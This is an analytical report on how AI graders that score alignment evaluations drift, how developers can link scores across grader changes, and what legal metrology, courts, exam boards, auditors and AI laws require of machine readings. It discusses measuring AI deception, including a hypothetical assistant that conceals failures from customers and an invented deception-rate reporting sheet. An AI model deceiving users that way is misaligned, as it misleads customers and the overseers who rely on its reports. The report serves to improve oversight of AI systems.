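The thresholds are provisional, since Zhang and Yang formalised them after seeing much of their data. The boundary between the second and third remedies also looks less clear than the table suggests. On the larger pool of proposals outside the anchor set, the rankings from Qwen's two versions matched each other less closely than either version's rankings matched its own, although Zhang and Yang classify the change in Qwen as mainly a shift in origin. Calibration could correct most of the difference in Qwen's average score, but a straight-line correction removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. A developer who needs only the average could accept the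 remaining variation, but one who selects individual proposals should re-score them.

Zhang and Yang then applied the fixed thresholds to OpenAI's switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the newer model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations and 12.5% of pass-or-fail decisions changed, so the audit recommended calibration. On the larger pool, it was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of decisions changed. Calibrating on the anchors reduced the share of changed decisions to 19%.

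In this case, the audit led to a useful remedy but understated the problem. With Gemma, it overstated the shift, which was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool. Deliberately flawed anchors are good for detecting a loss of resolution. To estimate the size of a shift, the developer needs anchors drawn at random from the material the grader scores.

### Newer graders are not always better

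A developer might accept some disruption if each new grader were more accurate. Yang (not the Yang who co-wrote Zhang's paper) tested eight AI graders on four datasets and found little sign of steady improvement. The graders were four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax, and Yang compared each with the next size or release. Only two of the 18 comparisons, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size, showed a clear improvement after correction for the number of tests. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons did. Small improvements could have gone undetected, but the largest difference between successive MiniMax releases on the three datasets of paired answers was 2.2 percentage points.

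When scores change after a switch to a new grader, the reason may be that the new grader is more capable, that it is biased in a different direction, or that the parser handles its replies differently. Yang calls this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The test used 92 pairs. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and only labels they felt strongly about were kept. Baig and colleagues estimated that a human expert would match the labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly distinguishable from chance.

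A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test could have missed modest differences between models. Still, the results give a developer little reason to replace a grader of safety proposals just because a newer model is available, even if the newer model is much better at mathematics or programming.

### Linking scores from two graders

The company whose misalignment score fell from 2.0 to 1.6 can use anchors to estimate how much of the fall came from the grader. Suppose the old grader scored the old model and a new grader scored the new model. Both graders then score the same 200 anchor transcripts, and the new grader's scores are 0.3 points lower on average. The simplest correction subtracts this difference:

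improvement in the system = total fall − fall on the anchors = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

The estimate has three sources of uncertainty. Suppose each model's average has a standard error of 0.04. If the differences between the graders' scores on individual anchors have a standard deviation of 1.0, the average difference has a standard error of 1.0/√200, or about 0.07. The errors are independent, so their squares add up:

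standard error = √(0.04² + 0.04² + 0.07²) = 0.09

The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.08 to 0.28, so the data are compatible with a modest improvement, no change or a slight decline. If the company had ignored the change of grader, it would have reported an improvement of 0.4 ± 0.11, which looks conclusive. More anchors would narrow the corrected interval, but even an unlimited number would leave a margin of ±0.11 from uncertainty in the two models' averages. To establish an improvement of 0.1, the company would also need more audit transcripts.

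This calculation assumes that the new grader would also have lowered the old model's average by 0.3. That would hold if the new grader scored every transcript 0.3 points lower, but a transcript that already has a 1, the lowest score on the scale, can't go any lower. In an audit where most transcripts score 1, the whole difference has to come from the transcripts with higher scores.

For example, 50 of the 200 anchors might contain serious misbehaviour. If the new grader scores those anchors 1.2 points lower and the rest the same, the average difference is 0.3. But if only a tenth of the old model's transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, the new grader would lower that model's average by only 0.12, to 1.88. The improvement to 1.6 is then 0.28, nearly three times the first estimate. The company can find this problem by calculating the difference separately for anchors with low and high scores,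 and correct it by weighting the anchors to match the mix of transcripts in the audit.

Weighting by score is not enough if the new grader also treats kinds of misbehaviour differently. It may score omissions higher and false statements lower. If the new model being graded lies more often but omits less, its score could fall even though the old grader's scores would have shown no improvement. A correction based on old anchors could miss this error or make it worse. A published rate with a cutoff, such as the share of transcripts that score at least 7, also needs its own check, because a correction to the average doesn't show how many transcripts have moved across the cutoff.

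### Keep, overlap or re-score

The company could avoid all these calculations by keeping the old grader. This is easiest with an open-weight model, because the company can store the exact files. A commercial provider may update or withdraw a model, and Zhu and Zhang found that the information attached to its replies does not show how stable the model is. An old grader may also misjudge transcripts from more capable systems, so the company could end up with a consistent series that misses new kinds of misbehaviour. Keeping the old grader makes sense for short-term comparisons, such as a test of two versions of a prompt.

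For a longer series, the company can use both the old and new graders for at least one release. If both score the old and the new model, it doesn't need anchors to link the two series. If both score the new model higher, that would be good evidence of an improvement, as long as they don't miss the same problems. If they disagree, people should read the transcripts that produced the disagreement. The company has to plan this overlap before the old grader becomes unavailable.

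A developer can save its transcripts and have a new grader score them years later, which gives the cleanest comparison. In the example, the new grader's scores for the old model's transcripts would replace the uncertain 0.3 with a direct comparison. The margin would shrink from 0.18 to about 0.11 if the new grader's scores varied as much as the old one's.

When a developer changes the test itself, it has to rerun the old model on the new version. OpenAI did this after it updated some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026. It added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix to the system card, so readers can compare Astra with later models on the same tests.

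Re-scoring everything can be expensive, but re-scoring a sample is sometimes enough. Zhang and Yang simulated a pipeline for finding the 30% of proposals that the new Qwen version would rate highest. Selecting by the old scores alone matched that set with an F1 score of 0.78. Using new scores for 80 to 150 proposals and a statistical model for the rest raised the F1 score to between 0.90 and 0.94. But matching the new grader more closely is an improvement only if it rates proposals better than the old one, and by the human reviewers' ratings, a simple calibration on the anchors led to a slightly better selection.

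A developer can re-score only what it has kept. Yang learned this from an experiment in which pairs of AI graders debated before giving a verdict. The debates seemed to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But the program had counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A, and it had saved neither the original replies nor a record of which were unreadable. So Yang couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. For each audit, a developer should store the transcripts, the grader's full replies, the prompt, the settings and the parser's errors.

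Re-scoring also lets a developer try several new graders and publish the results from the one that shows the steadiest improvement. To prevent this, the developer should choose the grader before seeing the re-scored series, and publish the old figures beside the new ones. It also needs new human labels for a sample, because the old grader's sensitivity and specificity don't apply to its replacement. A regulated tool such as AIM-NASH may also need a new approval after a major change.

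If the old grader is no longer available and nobody kept the old transcripts, its anchor scores may still allow a rough link between the old and new series. Without those scores, the developer should start a new series and mark the break in its charts.

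## What courts, examiners, regulators and auditors require of a machine reading

Legal metrology is the body of law that puts certain instruments, such as fuel pumps, shop scales and police breath testers, under official control. It lets people with conflicting interests, such as buyers and sellers or drivers and prosecutors, rely on the same reading. An AI developer can usually replace its grader, or leave a break in its charts, without asking anyone, but a petrol station owner doesn't have that freedom with a fuel pump.

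### How the law controls a fuel pump

National authorities evaluate new designs, verify instruments, inspect them in use and reject those that fail, as *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024) describes. Many follow models from OIML, which has 64 member states. OIML's guidance on software, *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), binds a manufacturer only where a country has put it into law.

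The manufacturer first submits the design for type evaluation, documenting every function and command that could affect the measurement and attesting that none are hidden. Examiners test a specimen against reference measurements and check that its errors stay within a legal limit, the maximum permissible error. For instruments at higher risk of fraud, they may also read the source code. The certificate lists every approved software version.

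An approved design doesn't guarantee that each copy works, so inspectors also verify individual instruments. To check a fuel pump, an inspector dispenses fuel into a certified measuring can and compares the volume with the pump's display.

A seal then shows whether anyone has changed the instrument since. In one of OIML's examples, a counter that nobody can reset goes up by one whenever someone changes a protected setting, and its original value is marked on the case. If the case is marked 7 but the counter shows 8, the instrument is considered unverified, as it would be if a physical seal were broken.

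OIML allows two kinds of software update. After a verified update, the owner should not use the instrument for legal purposes until an inspector has verified it again. A traced update needs no new verification, but the instrument must confirm that the software came from the certificate holder and arrived unaltered. It must also record the time and both version numbers in a log that nobody can erase. Calibration settings should change only through a verified update. A provider that changes the model behind a grader without notice would not meet the requirements for either kind of update.

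The 2023 edition also covers instruments whose settings change during use, including those that keep learning. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm, the training process and the training data, and explain how an inspector can check a device that has changed since its approval. Every result must carry a mark showing that a module with changing settings helped produce it. OIML warns that a functional test covers the module only as it was when tested, and that the usual assumptions about performance between test points may not hold. An examiner who has tested a scale at 1 kg and 2 kg can trust it at 1.5 kg, but nobody knows which essays lie "between" two others for an AI grader. The warning about performance between test points also applies to a locked grader, whose settings no longer change.

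European authorities cooperate through WELMEC, whose *Software Guide* (2026) is also advisory. An examiner lists everything that needs protection, such as the software, settings and stored results, and checks each item against a list of known ways to tamper. Protection can mean preventing a change or making it detectable. Detection is useful for AI graders because a customer can't stop a provider from updating a model but may be able to detect the update with anchors.

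| Step | Fuel pump | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | An authority tests the design and lists the approved versions | AIM-NASH has an approval of this kind. Alignment graders have none |
| Individual verification | An inspector compares the pump with a certified volume | The developer can compare the grader with human labels on each new kind of material |
| Seal | A broken seal or changed counter reveals tampering | A checksum, a short code that changes if a file changes, can protect the prompt, rubric, parser and downloaded model |
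| Software control | Updates require new verification or leave a permanent record | The developer keeps version numbers and a change log |
| Re-inspection | An authority tests the pump again | The developer re-scores its anchors |

Sealing and logging are easy to apply to AI systems, but it is harder to reproduce a certified reference, a legal limit on error, and an inspector who can take the instrument out of use. Developers of alignment graders currently choose their own references and limits and do their own inspections.

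### Access to the code of a breath tester

People can contest a reading even when the instrument has official approval. In *State v. Chun*, drivers charged with drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger. They argued that they could not judge its reliability without seeing the source code, and experts for both sides eventually examined the code. They found an error that could make the final result wrong when a driver gave three breath samples instead of two.

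In 2008, the state's Supreme Court held that the device was reliable enough in general, but ordered changes to the software and a correction for the affected results. It also required prosecutors to supply key calibration documents. Access to the code had exposed a fault that ordinary calibration could easily miss because it arose only in an unusual sequence, but the fault did not make every reading worthless.

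Access to the code would help the opposing side less when the grader is a language model. An expert could find a mistake in the parser, such as rounding every doubtful mark down, but could not learn how the model grades by reading its billions of weights. The opposing side would gain more from running the locked grader on its own cases and seeing the human labels.

### Proposed Rule 707

US federal courts test the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Rule 702 does not clearly cover a machine's output when no expert presents it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presses a button and reports a facial recognition match without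 knowing how the system works.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Its August 2025 draft applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, according to Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom*. The committee held two hearings on the draft and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

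The most common complaint was that the draft was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. This objection is sound, and the committee has since limited its draft to artificial intelligence.

A second group of critics saw no need for a rule. In *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the lawyer Maya Williams (2026) reports that the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The need for a rule remains disputed, partly because nobody has a good count of how often this happens.

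Others feared that Rule 707 would encourage lawyers to replace experts with software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's reply seems right, since a rule that adds conditions would make it harder to introduce software output without an expert.

In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule. A party offering AI output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give reasonable notice so that the other side could prepare.

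Suppose customers sue a company because its AI assistant concealed failures, and the company wants to show the jury a low deception rate from an AI grader. Under the redraft, an employee who had merely run the grader could not normally introduce that figure. According to the explanatory note, the judge would consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether someone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, which would be doubtful if the company had tested it only on staged conversations
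- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing side can get access
- whether the opposing side has received enough information about how and why it works.

A judge should usually find a system's result unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But an expert could persuade the judge otherwise by describing how the system was trained and showing through validation studies that its error rate is low. This approach is sensible for language models, because people can count their errors without understanding how they work.

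The note doesn't define a low error rate, and for a grader, what counts as low depends on the claim. When deception is rare and most flags are false, a single flag would be weak evidence about one customer's conversation, but a deception rate corrected for the grader's errors might still be good evidence about the assistant in general.

Another problem is that the opposing lawyer can't cross-examine a program. The lawyer could instead call an expert, show that the system gives inconsistent results, or offer data that contradict it. The note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

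None of this is in force. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to consult technology experts before deciding whether to publish the redraft for comment. It was also studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges (Overley 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). It scheduled its next meeting for October 15 in Boston, with a symposium on whether the rule is needed (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

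For now, a judge can apply Rule 702 when an expert relies on AI. Without an expert, the party offering the output may only need to authenticate it under Rule 901(b)(9), with evidence that the process produces an accurate result. The standard of proof is much lower, since the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the output authentic.

### Exam marks and re-marks

A computer program alone marks most written answers in STAAR, the Texas state school tests. The Texas Education Agency introduced the program widely in 2024, after training it on about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice. Under the agency's plan, people would re-score about a quarter of answers, including those on which the program had low confidence and those with unusual features such as slang.

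A parent or school district can request a re-score for a $50 fee, which the state waives if the score goes up. Dallas's school district reported sending in about 4,600 tests, of which a little over 40% came back with higher scores. That share isn't the program's error rate, because a district has good reason to choose tests that seem too low or fall just short of a pass, and a second human marker would also change some marks. It also doesn't measure how many scores were too high, since hardly anyone pays to have those checked.

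England's exam regulator, Ofqual, took the opposite position in its 2024 policy on AI. An exam board that used AI as the sole marker of any essay would break Ofqual's rules, which require human judgement. Boards may use AI to help check the quality of human marking.

A school in England can ask the exam board to review a mark. The reviewer corrects marking errors but leaves any mark that a reasonable marker could have given. If the school still disagrees, it can appeal to the board and then ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed the proper procedures. In summer 2019, boards changed about a fifth of the GCSE, AS and A-level grades that schools challenged, or about 1% of all grades.

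Reviews of this kind are better at catching occasional human mistakes than the errors of an AI grader, which can affect every essay. If a grader gave every essay two marks too few and reviewers accepted differences of up to three marks, each review would uphold the mark even though the whole year group had been treated unfairly. The models in the ENEM study differed enough in severity to make this a realistic worry. An exam board that adopted AI marking would need to compare a random sample of the AI's marks with human marks before issuing any results, and correct the whole group's marks if the average was off.

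### Evidence in a financial audit

Auditors of company accounts use automated tools to read contracts and flag unusual payments. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard AS 1105 requires auditors to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence. Auditors must test the accuracy and completeness of any information the company produced, or test the controls that protect its accuracy and completeness.

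The PCAOB has added requirements for technology-assisted analysis, which apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. If a company passes on bank records in electronic form, for example, the auditor must understand where the records came from and either check that the company hasn't altered them or test its controls against alteration. An auditor who uses a tool to select transactions for investigation must also follow up on the transactions the tool selects.

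The international standard, ISA 500, also requires relevant and reliable evidence and checks on company data. Its issuing board has been revising it, partly in response to automated tools. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate for a tool. The auditor has to justify relying on the tool and remains responsible for the audit opinion.

US auditors must also keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the work and its conclusions. Alignment reports would benefit from the same standard. A qualified outsider should be able to start from the transcripts and work out how the developer got the result shown in its chart.

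Investors can't request a second reading of a suspicious invoice, so they depend on the courts and on inspectors, who review samples of audits. Errors can go unnoticed if nobody tracks how well automated tools work. In 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council found that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how these tools affected audit quality.

### What AI laws ask of evaluations

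The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models deals most directly with the quality of evaluations. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models commit to evaluations that are reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means roughly that the evaluation has no flaws in method that would distort its result, and external validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test.

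Signatories also commit to bringing in independent evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe. It would be hard to claim internal validity for an evaluation whose grader has an unknown specificity, but the code sets no minimum specificity.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, including false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

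From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

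None of the four appears to set a standard for the graders, such as a minimum sensitivity or a required number of human labels. An independent audit may not test the graders either. If auditors check only whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, they can finish without labelling any transcripts. A company could therefore follow every rule and still produce poor measurements.

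People outside the company also have few ways to contest a score. Public authorities enforce these laws, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. A customer who doubts a published deception rate can complain to an authority but has no equivalent of the Texas re-score.

### A reporting sheet for an AI reading

A standard sheet could at least give outsiders what they need to challenge a score. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting six kinds of context with an AI evaluation: who the auditor is, the scope, the method, the auditor's access and resources, the safeguards for the integrity of the process, and how others can review it. The paper found that most existing reports left out important parts of this context, such as conflicts of interest and the level of access to the model.

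Audit cards cover the circumstances of an evaluation better than the accuracy of its grader. The sheet below therefore adds the measurand, the corrected result and its uncertainty, and evidence about the grader's errors. The score is the deception rate from the earlier June test run. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Percentage of transcripts in the June run, excluding role-play and fiction, in which the assistant leaves an ordinary user with a false belief about the task that it had the information to prevent |
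| Decision | Whether customers may receive the assistant's reports without a human check |
| Rule set before the run | Remove the human check only if the whole 95% interval is below 3% |
| Material | 10,000 staged conversations, all in English |
| Grader | Version 1.3, with archived model version, prompt, rubric, parser and settings |
| Raw reading | 8.0% flagged |
| Human reference | Two people independently labelled 500 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing the flags. They agreed on 486 (kappa 0.65), and a third person settled the other 14 |
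| Corrected result | 3.6%, 95% interval 2.3% to 5.0% |
| Grader's errors | Caught 17 of 19 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flagged 25 of 481 honest ones |
| Repeatability | Six of 500 labels changed in a same-day rerun |
| Other graders | Two other companies' models flagged 5.9% and 11.2% of the same transcripts |
| Drift | Three of 200 anchor labels changed since May, about as many as in a same-day rerun |
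| Link to real use | Unknown. No data on whether changes in this rate predict customer complaints |
| Auditor and interests | The company's own staff ran the test. It also paid the labellers |
| Access and review | An outside reviewer may relabel the 500 transcripts and run version 1.3 on new ones. The company will publish any correction |
| Uses not supported | Judging one transcript from its flag, or comparing models without separate human labels for each |
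| Outcome | Rule not met. The human check stays |

The most serious weakness is in the human reference row. The labellers disagreed on 14 transcripts, and the final count of deceptive ones was only 19. Depending on how the third person judged those 14, the count could have been anywhere from 14 (2.8%) to 28 (5.6%). The published interval of 2.3% to 5.0% around the 3.6% estimate doesn't include this uncertainty, and a reader who saw only those figures couldn't tell that it was missing.

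The rows also show that the company should next discuss the 14 disputed transcripts, clarify the rubric and label a fresh sample. Running the grader on another 10,000 conversations would do little to settle the definition.

### Does the paperwork make weak measurements look strong?

Sheets like this could do harm. A long form with intervals and version numbers looks scientific, and a busy official may check that every row is filled in without asking whether the entries are any good. A company could fill in each row truthfully but still choose easy scenarios, lenient labellers and a convenient definition, then cite the completed sheet as though someone had approved the measurement. Companies would gain more from doing this as more institutions accept the form.

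Even when an authority has examined the evidence, people who know only that a tool is "qualified" may never learn about its failures. EMA approved AIM-NASH, for example, even though the tool failed its reproducibility target on three features. EMA's reasons are on the public record.

Refusing to use a sheet wouldn't solve this, though. Developers already publish alignment scores, and readers can give an undocumented score as much weight as a documented one. Without the sheet in the example, a critic would have to guess at the labellers' disagreement, the lack of evidence from real use and the company's control over the test.

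The sheet should show "Unknown" beside the headline figure if the missing information affects the decision. It should not give a total score for completeness, because a sheet with 16 strong rows and no human labels would score high. A missing row should also narrow what the company can claim. Without human labels, for instance, the company could report only the raw reading.

Even then, the sheet remains the company's own account. A fuel pump's certificate deserves trust because an inspector can test the pump with a certified can and take it out of use if it dispenses less fuel than it shows. For the deception rate, the nearest equivalent would be an outside reviewer who can relabel the 500 transcripts and require the company to withdraw the figure if the original labels prove wrong. At ten minutes per transcript, one person could relabel them all in about 83 hours.
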